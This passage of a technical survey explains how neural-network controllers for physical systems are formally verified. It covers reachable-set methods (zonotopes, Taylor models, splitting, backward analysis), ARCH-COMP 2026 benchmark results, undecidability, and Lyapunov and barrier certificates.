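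An undamped oscillator sampled eight times per cycle rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step. A square of starting states turns but never changes size. But a verifier that encloses the states in an upright box at each step needs a box √2 times as wide as the last, because it has to contain the whole previous box after rotation. After eight steps, the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true square, which has returned to its starting position.

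### Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope avoids the problem by describing a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ

The coordinates share the factors, so the set represents which values can occur together. To rotate a zonotope, or apply any other linear map, the verifier applies the map to c and to each vector g, and the result is exact. With zonotopes, the computed square in the oscillator example would never grow.

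Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their centre, so they fit curved sets badly. For example, the points (a, a²) trace a parabola as a runs from −1 to 1, and any zonotope around it also contains much empty space. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors, so it can describe the parabola exactly. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a plant whose equations are polynomials adds no error. However, the description gets longer with each step. To keep the computation manageable, verifiers periodically merge the less important terms into a simpler set, which loses some of the dependence on the original factors.

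A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state together with an interval that bounds the error. It suits plants with sines, cosines and other smooth functions. The verifier replaces these functions with the first terms of their Taylor series. For sin(x), the polynomial x − x³/6 is wrong by at most |x|⁵/120. This bound is less than 0.0003 on [−0.5, 0.5]. On [−2, 2], which is four times as wide, it is about 0.27, or 1,024 times as large.

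Some functions are much harder to approximate with a Taylor series than the sine. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, and the terms shrink only while |x| is below 0.2. At x = 1 each term is 25 times as large as the one before, so adding terms makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar found that the degree-10 Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval instead of a single point, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The functions that controllers use to switch smoothly between modes have the same problem, and a sharper switch narrows the set that a Taylor series can handle. In closed-loop tests, replacing Taylor with Chebyshev polynomials changed some verdicts from "unknown" to "verified". It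 made no difference on polynomial plants, where the verifier has nothing to approximate.

The network and the plant often need different set types, and converting between them can lose the precision each provides. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, note that precise methods already existed for plants, using Taylor models, and for networks, using zonotopes. Simply alternating between the two loses dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. Later methods use a common representation throughout. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), linear bounds on the policy convert a Taylor model of the current state into one of the action. A second calculation then carries the state through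 the control interval with that action held constant, so the enclosure also covers the motion between decisions.

With enough computation, a verifier can avoid approximating the network. A hybrid zonotope adds factors that must be exactly −1 or 1, and one such factor can record whether a ReLU unit is active. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for loops in which ReLU networks with an internal memory represent both the policy and the plant. Exact sets require much more computation as the number of two-valued factors grows, so the method lets the user cap that number and uses linear bounds for the remaining units.

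### Splitting the starting set

When the sets still grow too large, the verifier can divide X0 into pieces and run the whole analysis on each. In the halving example, bounding the policy and plant separately turns a piece with centre c and half-width r into one with centre c/2 and half-width 1.5r at each step. The centre is correct but the width is too large, so narrower pieces stay within the limit for longer. The computed bounds break the limit at step 2 with one piece, step 4 with two and step 6 with four. The number of pieces needed grows quickly, from 29 to prove the requirement for 10 steps to about 5.5 million for 40 steps.

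That is for one state variable. Dividing each of four variables into 29 parts would produce about 707,000 pieces for the 10-step proof. Splitting therefore works best when combined with a method that already preserves dependencies, because it then has to reduce only the error from curvature. That error falls quickly as sets get narrower. Halving the width of a set cuts the error bound for the sine above by a factor of 32.

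A starting set can be divided into more pieces along some variables than others. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP, the JuliaReach team divided the starting set for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes. Each box is a separate problem, so the boxes can be checked in parallel, although JuliaReach ran them one after another and finished in 66 seconds.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, represent all T steps as one large network, with a copy of the policy and the plant model for every step. They propagate linear bounds through this whole network, so the bounds at the last step still depend on the starting state. Where the bounds are too loose, their algorithm, CLIPPER, can divide the starting set, divide the range of a state at a later step, or split a single ReLU unit. This extends branch and bound from the policy network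 to the entire closed loop. The drawback is that the combined network gets large. The ARCH-COMP docking policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, so 40 copies of it contain 20,480 hidden units.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also work backwards from U, computing the states that lead into it. If none of these states is in the starting set X0, the system is safe. In the halving example, a state beyond 2 can only come from one beyond 4, which can only come from one beyond 8, so the states that lead into U get farther from [−1, 1] with every step back.

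Disturbances such as wind complicate the definition because one state may then have several successors. For an unsafe set, the verifier must over-approximate the set of states from which some disturbance may lead there. For a goal region, it must under-approximate the set of states from which the system is certain to arrive whatever the disturbance, because an overestimate could include a starting state from which the system never reaches the goal.

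Going backwards through a network is harder than going forwards because many different states can produce the same action. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) encode the policy and an enclosure of the plant as a mixed-integer program. They require the next state to lie in the target, then find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate of the present state. These values define a box containing every state that can lead to the target in one step. The first box tends to be far too large because the search covers the whole operating region. They therefore repeat the search within the box just found, which tightens the bounds on the network and the plant, until the box stops shrinking. The final boxes were more than 40 times smaller in volume than those of the best earlier tool on a simplified car, and more than 2,900 times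 smaller on a rotating rigid body. Both took less time to compute.

For a goal region, the procedures propose a candidate box and then check it. The most successful of the three tests many sample states, fits a large box inside the region spanned by those that reach the goal region, and runs a forward analysis from the box to try to prove that every state in it does too. If the proof fails, the procedure tries again with a smaller box.

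The Hamilton–Jacobi method, an older approach to backward analysis, places a grid over the state space. Working back from the final time, it computes for each grid point how close the system will come to the unsafe set in the remaining time under worst-case disturbances. The value is negative if the system would enter the set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to fixed neural network policies, using a network verifier to bound the possible actions at each state. The method can follow sets of almost any shape, so it avoids much of the looseness of boxes and zonotopes. But a grid with 100 points per axis has a million points for three state variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

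### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines the two directions by following the starting states forwards for most of the time span and the target backwards for the rest, then comparing the two sets at the step where they meet. Suppose the halving system has to be within 0.1 of zero after four steps. Two steps forwards from [−1, 1] give [−0.25, 0.25], and two steps backwards from [−0.1, 0.1] give [−0.4, 0.4]. The first set lies inside the second, so every trajectory reaches the goal. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, FABRIC checks that no forward set overlaps the unsafe set and that the last forward set contains no state from which the system could enter it in the remaining steps.

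The potential advantage is that neither analysis has to run long enough for its errors to grow too large. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three systems derived from ARCH-COMP. For each system, they trained policies of three sizes to imitate a conventional controller. The table gives the times for the largest policies. The forward method proves in a single run that the system reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe set. FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its column gives the sum of the two times.

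| System | Hidden units | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 layers of 200 | 3 s | 26 s |
| Car (unicycle model) | 1 layer of 1,000 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Rigid body (attitude control) | 3 layers of 128 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

FABRIC was nearly four times as fast as forward analysis on the car, but took eight times as long on TORA and about twice as long on the rigid body. On the car, it analysed only the last 3 of 50 steps backwards. On the rigid body, the run for the unsafe set was faster than forward analysis and the run for the goal was slower, so the best choice there would depend on the property being checked. The researchers chose by hand how many steps to analyse in each direction and leave automating that choice to future work.

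### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP gives a broader view, since it runs different tools on the same problems and the same hardware. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth, immrax, works with intervals or polytopes and is very fast, but it reported results on only five of the benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues list all the verdicts, of which these are a selection:

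| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle: reach a goal region within 10 s | verified, 8 s | verified, 11 s | verified, 7 s | – |
| TORA, ReLU policy: stay within bounds for 20 s | verified, 9 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 66 s | – |
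| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | unknown, 6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 1 s | falsified, 0.4 s | – |
| Airplane: stay within bounds for 2 s | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 2 s | – |
| Quadrotor: climb to a set height and stay there | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 10 s | – |
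| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a cart | verified for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking: obey the speed limit for 40 s | unknown, 95 s | – | unknown, 7 s | – |

For the quadrotor, the choice of method affected both how long verification took and whether it succeeded on the full starting set. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, and its starting set allows deviations of up to 0.4 in each of the three positions and three velocities. CROWN-Reach split three of these six ranges into eight parts and a fourth into two, giving 1,024 subsets, and took almost an hour. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have given 262,144 subsets. CORA took about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time. JuliaReach's enclosures were not precise enough to complete a proof until its developers shrank each range to a hundredth of its width.

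Falsifying a policy is usually much quicker than verifying one. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found a violation by starting every variable at the top of its starting range. The pendulum policy called "more robust" fails, but the tools test it against tighter limits than the one called "less robust", so the verdicts don't show which policy is better.

One benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows its networks' advice stays clear of others, a question Katz and colleagues left open for ACAS Xu. It uses VerticalCAS, a related system with nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is already descending. It must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds. For a pilot who responds with a medium acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for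 initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and falsified it for 25.5 and 28.5. For a pilot who responds in the least helpful way permitted, only the slowest descent passed. Each result took less than half a second.

The violations at the two fastest descents are weak evidence about the networks, because the model limits acceleration to a third of gravity. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be within 100 feet after two seconds, even if it pulls up as hard as the model allows from the first moment, so no policy could meet the requirement from there. The two aircraft are also still more than 20 seconds apart horizontally, so the violation is not yet a near miss. The verdict at 22.5 feet per second does depend on the advice and the pilot's response, because a hard enough climb would preserve the separation.

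No tool settled docking or the full cart-pole problem. In the cart-pole benchmark, the policy acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 decisions, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this benchmark because the policy acts so often. They attribute the failure on docking to its curved speed limit, but the CORA team also reports that its computed set "explodes over time" even though the simulated trajectories remain stable. This means accumulated error is part of the problem on docking, at least for CORA, and a simpler speed limit might not be enough to solve it.

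Progress from 2025 to 2026 was modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks and the same four tools, plus a fifth, NNV. The verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed in 2026. The clearest improvement was in speed, after the JuliaReach team rewrote its Taylor model software. JuliaReach's time on the "less robust" double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

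### How large a policy the tools can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 9 outputs. FABRIC's largest policy has 1,000 neurons in a single layer but only four inputs, so it contains fewer than 10,000 weights and biases. The largest image classifier that α,β-CROWN handled in VNN-COMP has 138 million weights and biases.

Much of this gap comes from repetition. A single decision requires one pass through the network, whereas a proof over 50 steps must account for 50 passes and the plant's response to each. The tools that preserve the most dependence between steps have to solve larger problems, while those that treat each step separately produce looser sets of reachable states. Akinwande and colleagues wrote *Closing the Loop* to narrow this gap. They judge that the best existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes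 and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

Current robot policies are larger than the ARCH-COMP policies and have different architectures. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units. The best robot policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, or diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. These policies often take camera images as input, and even a 64 × 64 color image consists of 12,288 numbers, about a thousand times as many inputs as the largest ARCH-COMP policy has.

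Verifying a camera-based policy together with its system would also require equations that give the image the robot sees in every possible state. Lin and colleagues avoid this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the image, and a controller steers using that estimate. In the verification, they replace the camera and network with the true state plus an error of limited size, and prove safety for every error within the limit. The image network can therefore be any size, but the proof holds only if the real errors stay within the limit, which verifying the controller does not establish.

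### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Faster computers and tighter sets will extend these limits, but no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it will ever enter a given set. Proofs of such results usually rely on a complicated plant, but Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this one with a plant that simply takes the policy's output as the next state. The policy is a ReLU network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and there is only one starting state.

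The proof makes the network run a computer program with two counters. Each numbered line of the program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it eventually stops. The three state variables hold the current line number p and the two counters, and each pass through the network executes one line.

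ReLU units are well suited to this. For whole numbers p, the expression

s = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

equals 1 if the program is at line k and 0 otherwise. If line k adds 1 to a counter c, the network outputs c + s. If it subtracts 1, the network outputs ReLU(c − s), which also keeps the counter from going below zero. For a jump, ReLU(s − c) equals 1 only if the program is at line k and the counter is zero, so the network can multiply it by the length of the jump and add the result to the line number. The closed loop reaches the set "p is the last line" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide the first question would also decide the second, which is impossible.

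The result holds only when there is no time limit. Over a fixed number of steps, a ReLU policy and a plant with piecewise-linear equations turn a starting set with flat sides into a finite collection of such sets, so a verifier can in principle compute them all and get an exact answer. It can also keep adding steps and will eventually find a violation if there is one, but if the system is safe, this search never ends.

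A proof of safety for all time therefore needs an argument about the particular system that covers infinitely many steps at once. The halving example has an easy one. One step takes the interval [−1, 1] into [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside [−1, 1], so no trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] can leave it.

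## Proving safety or stability for all time

A proof over T steps does not cover step T + 1, so the vehicle that hits a wall at its fourth step would pass a three-step check. The proof for the halving example used a set that one step maps into itself, and the same argument works for any closed loop once someone has found a suitable set.

### Sets that map into themselves

As before, g(x) = f(x, π(x)) is one step of the closed loop. A set S is inductive, or forward invariant, if g(x) lies in S for every x in S. If S also contains all the initial states X0 and none of the unsafe states U, the system is safe forever, because it starts in S and every step keeps it there. The verifier has to analyse only one step, however long the system will run. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for such sets for existing AI controllers, and argue that a set with no unsafe states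 would give certification authorities the assurance they now lack.

Reachability analysis sometimes produces an inductive set by itself. If the newest computed set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is inductive and the verifier can stop. For example, the undamped oscillator rotates its state by 45 degrees per step. If it starts in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the square becomes a diamond with corners 1.41 from the centre after one step, and returns to the original square after two. The union of the square and the diamond is an eight-pointed star that maps onto itself, so two steps of analysis are enough to bound the state for all time.

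The square alone is not inductive, although every trajectory that starts in it stays nearby. Loose bounds can also prevent a verifier from proving that a set is inductive. In the halving example, a verifier that bounds the policy and the plant separately can show only that the successors of [−1, 1] lie in [−1.5, 1.5], which does not prove that [−1, 1] maps into itself.

Some sets are not inductive under any policy, and a given policy may fail to keep the system in a set even when another policy could. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) includes a test with a very simple system, a mass pushed along a line by a network with three hidden units. The initial policy was deliberately bad and let the mass leave the target set. Training took 625 iterations to produce a policy that kept it inside.

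### k-induction

Sometimes the requirement itself is not inductive, but becomes provable if the verifier may assume more than one step of good behavior. k-induction uses this idea and has two parts:

- Base case: from every state in X0, the requirement holds at steps 0 to k − 1.
- Induction step: from any state at all, if the requirement holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one.

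Together, the base case and the induction step prove that the requirement holds at every step. With k = 1, the induction step shows that the states that meet the requirement form an inductive set.

Suppose the oscillator must keep both coordinates within [−1, 1] and starts with both within [−0.7, 0.7]. For k = 1 the induction step fails, because the corner (1, 1) meets the requirement but moves to (0, 1.41), which does not. For k = 2 it succeeds, because two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees. This rotation maps the allowed square onto itself, so a state that was inside two steps ago is inside now. The base case also holds, since both coordinates are still within [−0.99, 0.99] after the first step. The oscillator therefore meets the requirement forever.

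A larger k makes the assumption stronger but the query bigger, because the verifier must encode a copy of the policy and the plant for every step. A failed induction step doesn't refute the policy, because the counterexample may start from a state that the closed loop never reaches from X0.

Proving liveness takes an extra idea, because "the system has arrived" is false at the start and so cannot hold at every step. The usual solution is a ranking function, a quantity that has a lower limit and must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 within k steps for as long as the system has not arrived. The quantity can fall by ε only a limited number of times, so the system must eventually arrive. In the halving example, suppose the target is |x| ≤ 0.1 and the ranking function is |x|. Outside the target, each step lowers |x| by more than 0.05. Since |x| starts at no more than 1, this proves that the system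 arrives by step 18, though it actually arrives by step 4. ε must be fixed because a quantity that fell by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth could keep falling forever without losing a total of 1.

In docking, the deputy may drift away from the chief before it turns around, so the distance between them may not always decrease. Mandal and colleagues therefore verified a weaker condition for a redesigned policy, that k steps later either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than ε. They measure both as sums of absolute values, such as |x| + |y| for the distance, to keep the query piecewise linear. The deputy must move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling by more than ε until it became negative, which is impossible. It could still move away again afterwards, and Mandal and colleagues left the further condition needed to prove arrival to future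 work.

### Lyapunov functions

A certificate function assigns a number to every state, so that a claim about endless trajectories becomes a comparison between the number now and the number one step later. For stability at a target state x*, the function is a Lyapunov function V, which must satisfy three conditions:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1

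V is like a store of energy that the closed loop keeps draining. For x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), we can use V(x) = x². Then V(g(x)) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls by 0.75x² at each step and the third condition holds with κ = 0.75. Starting from x = 1, V takes the values 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on towards zero, so x must also approach zero.

A Lyapunov function V also provides inductive sets. V never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in the set {V < ρ}, for some level ρ, stays in it. If this set contains X0 and no state in U, the stability proof also proves safety. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to x*. Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so a proof usually certifies a smaller set {V < ρ} inside it.

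Designers can build V so that the first two conditions hold automatically and the verifier has to check only the third. For example, if the target is the origin and N is any network, V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + ε‖x‖², with a small ε > 0, is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses a sum of such terms.

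### One inequality over a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take a box as their input region, but {V < ρ} is usually curved. Demanding that V fall throughout a surrounding box D is too strict, because the box may contain states from which the system really does diverge. Li and colleagues instead require every x in D to satisfy one of two alternatives:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region to be certified.
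- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is still in D.

An "or" corresponds to a maximum and an "and" to a minimum, so the whole condition is a single inequality:

max( V(x) − ρ, min( (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)), m(x) ) ) ≥ 0 for every x in D

Here m(x) is the distance from g(x) to the nearest side of the box, counted as negative if g(x) is outside. The verifier can prove this by branch and bound, as it does for a single network. In practice α,β-CROWN checks the two parts of the "and" separately.

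The requirement that g(x) stay in D is easy to overlook. Suppose the oscillator is damped, so that each step also shrinks the state to 0.9 times its length, and let V = x² + y² with D = [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The state (0.95, 0.95) moves to (0, 1.21). V drops from 1.81 to 1.46, but the new state is outside D, where nothing has been checked. Setting ρ = 1.2 prevents this, because every successor of a state with V < 1.2 lies within 0.99 of the centre and is therefore in D.

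### Trouble near the target

The third condition becomes hard to prove close to x*, because V and its decrease both shrink to zero there. In the halving example, interval bounds on a piece [−r, r] around the target put V(x) in [0, r²] and V(g(x)) in [0, 0.25r²], so the largest apparent change in V is a rise of 0.25r². This is positive however small r is, so splitting never proves the condition on the piece that contains zero. On a piece [a, b] to the right of zero, the condition can be proved only if b < 2a, so the pieces must shrink towards the target. If the proof can leave out |x| < 0.01, seven pieces on each side are enough to cover the rest of [−1, 1].

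Another remedy is to allow a small error. A code example from Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and accepts any violation below 10⁻⁶. V is then at most 0.9 times its previous value plus 10⁻⁶, so it falls to about 10⁻⁵ but not necessarily to zero. The proof therefore shows convergence to a small neighborhood of the target.

Leaving out a small zone has a similar effect. For a continuous-time system, V then has to decrease only where its value lies between two levels, c1 and c2. If no trajectory can escape through the sides of the box, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c2 enters the set V ≤ c1 and remains there. The condition does not determine how the trajectory behaves inside that set.

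A separate analysis can cover states that a solver's proof leaves out. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions everywhere except in a small region around the equilibrium. Inside that region, the proof uses a linear approximation of the closed loop, whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts (the largest is −7.48), so small deviations die out. The approximation is accurate only near the equilibrium, so the excluded region must be small enough for this to work.

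### Barrier functions

Safety alone doesn't require anything to decrease towards a target. A barrier function B only has to separate the states the system can enter from the unsafe ones:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X0

B(x) > 0 for every x in U

B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The third condition makes {B ≤ 0} an inductive set. For the halving system with starting set [−1, 1] and limit |x| ≤ 2, B(x) = x² − 2 works. It is at most −1 on the starting set and greater than 2 on the unsafe states. Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, x² is at most 2, so B(g(x)) = 0.25x² − 2 is at most −1.5. The third condition therefore holds with a margin of at least 1.5, even near zero. A verifier can check this condition over a box as before, by proving that every x in the box satisfies either B(x) > 0, or both B(g(x)) ≤ 0 and g(x) is in the box.

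In continuous time, a trajectory can become unsafe only by crossing the surface B = 0, so it is enough to show that B is decreasing everywhere on that surface. This calculation uses the gradient of B, but a ReLU network has no gradient at the points where a unit switches. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) therefore uses a geometric condition on the directions in which a trajectory can leave the set.

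In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) cover the surface with small zonotopes and train B until the condition provably holds on all of them. Training succeeded on all 13 test systems from each of ten random starts. A system with nine state variables took 1.1 seconds on average, while one with two, whose equations contain an exponential, took 19 seconds. The complexity of the equations mattered more than the number of variables. None of these systems contains a neural policy, which would make the equations more complex.

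### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

For a reach-while-avoid task such as docking, one function can prove both safety and arrival. Mandal and colleagues require a function V and constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0 such that:

- V(x) ≥ γ for every state x.
- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal region with V(x) ≤ β.

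A trajectory starts with V at or below β. Until it reaches the goal, every step lowers V by at least ε, so V stays at or below β. V is at least α, which is greater than β, in every unsafe state, so the trajectory can't enter one. V also can't fall below γ, so the trajectory can take at most (β − γ)/ε steps before it reaches the goal.

In the halving example, with the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and the limit |x| ≤ 2, V = x² satisfies the conditions with γ = 0, β = 1 and α = 4. Outside the goal, V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is more than 0.0075, so ε = 0.0075. The state is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal within 133 steps. This bound is much weaker than the 18 steps given by V = |x|, because ε can be no larger than the smallest decrease outside the goal, and x² falls very slowly near the goal.

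The guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal, because the last condition doesn't apply to goal states. That is acceptable for docking, where arrival completes the task, but a robot that has to stay in its goal region needs a further proof.

When verifying the conditions, Mandal and colleagues check only a bounded part of the unsafe set for docking, because the full set extends to arbitrarily high speeds. They show separately that the system can't jump beyond that part. They find γ by repeatedly using the verifier to search for a state with a lower V than the lowest found so far, until none exists.

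### Finding a function for a policy that is already trained

These conditions can be used to check a function but not to find one. According to *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), classical control theory has no analytical method for deriving a Lyapunov function, and researchers now often train a second network to serve as V.

For a plant with linear equations, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, look for a quadratic, bowl-shaped function V defined by a matrix P. They assume only that each ReLU unit's output lies between 0 and its input z. Fixing the policy makes the search easier because finding P is then a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably, whereas searching for the policy and P together is not convex. If no such P exists, the policy may still be stable, because V may need a different shape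 or the description of the units may be too loose.

The main difficulty with certificate functions after training is that reinforcement learning rewards a policy for performance, and nothing in the reward favors policies for which some simple V falls at every step. Every safe closed loop has a barrier function, such as the B that equals −1 on all reachable states and 1 everywhere else. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a version of barrier functions that includes k-induction. But constructing the B above requires knowing the exact reachable set, and there may be no network of reasonable size that approximates B closely. A failed search for a barrier function therefore doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

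One example is a pendulum with a weak motor. In the version used by Long and colleagues, gravity exerts a torque of up to 10 units and the motor at most 2, so the policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up momentum. Any V that measures only the distance from upright must rise during these swings. Earlier proofs of stability for this task covered only small regions near upright.

Reinforcement learning often produces a natural candidate for V: the value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. This total should shrink as the system approaches its target, but discounting can prevent the value from doing so. Training usually multiplies costs by a factor λ < 1 for each step into the future. The value J then equals the cost of the current step plus λ times the next value, so J falls only if the current cost is more than (1 − λ)·J. J can therefore rise after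 a low-cost step early in a long maneuver.

Long and colleagues show that a proof method can fail on a stable policy. In their example, the system is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), and the optimal policy for a quadratic cost stabilizes it for every discount factor λ above 1/3. An established proof method, which adds a correction to the value function, succeeds only for λ above 0.81. At λ = 0.5, the closed loop multiplies x by about 0.72 at each step, so V = x² falls by 48% each time and is a Lyapunov function. The method still fails there because its conditions are stricter than necessary.

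They solve this by letting V rise temporarily. They require a weighted average of V over the next M steps to be lower than V now, with weights that average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be below the current one. With M = 2, this extends the proof for the example down to λ = 0.62, and larger values of M bring that limit closer to 1/3.

### A frozen policy and a joint design

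Long and colleagues then applied the method to finished policies for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and for swinging up a pole on a cart, which has four. They left the policies unchanged and trained only the weights and a correction to the value function, with M = 15 and M = 20. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for each of three pendulum policies and at all 1,000,000 for each of two cart-pole policies. They excluded a small ball around the target because trained policies often settle near it instead of exactly on it.

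These test results are strong, but they don't certify any region of the state space. At 95% confidence, the samples are consistent with violations in up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart-pole's. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying a policy together with a learned V and learned weights is still too demanding for existing tools.

α,β-CROWN could complete the proof when the policy and V were trained together, with fixed weights. For the pendulum, the certified region had a volume of 43 with the ordinary one-step condition and 90 with M = 3. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, the volume grew only from 103 to 114. Verification took longer with larger M because the tool has to bound several successive states. The multi-step condition also weakens the safety guarantee, because a trajectory may leave the certified region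 for a while before it converges.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, also trained both networks together, but for continuous-time systems. They built the policy so that its output at the target is exactly the action that holds the system there, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. They first trained for a large region of attraction, then trained on counterexamples to remove the remaining violations. The volumes below depend on the units of the state variables, so they can be compared only within a row.

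| System | State variables | Proved | Region volume (best earlier method) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | Convergence to a small set around the target | 2,947 (488) | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, larger control limit | 2 | Convergence to a small set around the target | 122 (24) | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Convergence to a small set around the target | 306 (0.9) | 21 hours |
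| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories never leave the set V ≤ 0.2 | – | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | Nothing | – | – |

The times rise from seconds with two variables to days with six, even with a version of α,β-CROWN extended for this purpose. This version adjusts the levels c1 and c2 while it runs. When it finds a counterexample, it shrinks the region to exclude the counterexample and keeps the parts already proved. dReal, the solver that many earlier studies used, took 25 minutes for the same pendulum and returned no answer for the cart-pole.

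For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified only the thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. A trajectory can't leave the set V ≤ 0.2 without crossing this shell, so the set is inductive, but the proof doesn't show that trajectories inside it converge. A search for counterexamples found none in a region more than 150,000 times as large as the best earlier one, which is evidence of stability but not a proof. Long and colleagues did prove convergence for a planar quadrotor, in discrete time. The continuous-time condition probably explains part of the difference, because it multiplies the gradient of V by the equations of motion, and linear bounds on such products are loose.

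For the full quadrotor, longer searches often found states where V, the candidate Lyapunov function, did not decrease, even after extended training. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. The counterexamples show that V is not a Lyapunov function, but the policy may still be stable.

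## Finding out why a verification run failed

The failed proof for the full quadrotor left open whether the policy or the Lyapunov function was at fault. Every failed run raises a question like this, and the right response depends on the cause. There are four possible causes:

| Cause | How it usually shows | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The policy violates the specification | "Falsified", with a counterexample | Map the failures, then retrain or repair the policy |
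| The bounds are too loose | "Unknown", with computed sets much wider than the spread of simulated trajectories | Tighten the bounds, then split |
| Time or memory ran out | A timeout or crash, with some pieces proved and others open | Check whether the run was still making progress, or try another tool |
| No policy could meet the specification from some starting states | "Falsified" for every policy, often soon after the start | Remove those starting states or relax the requirement |

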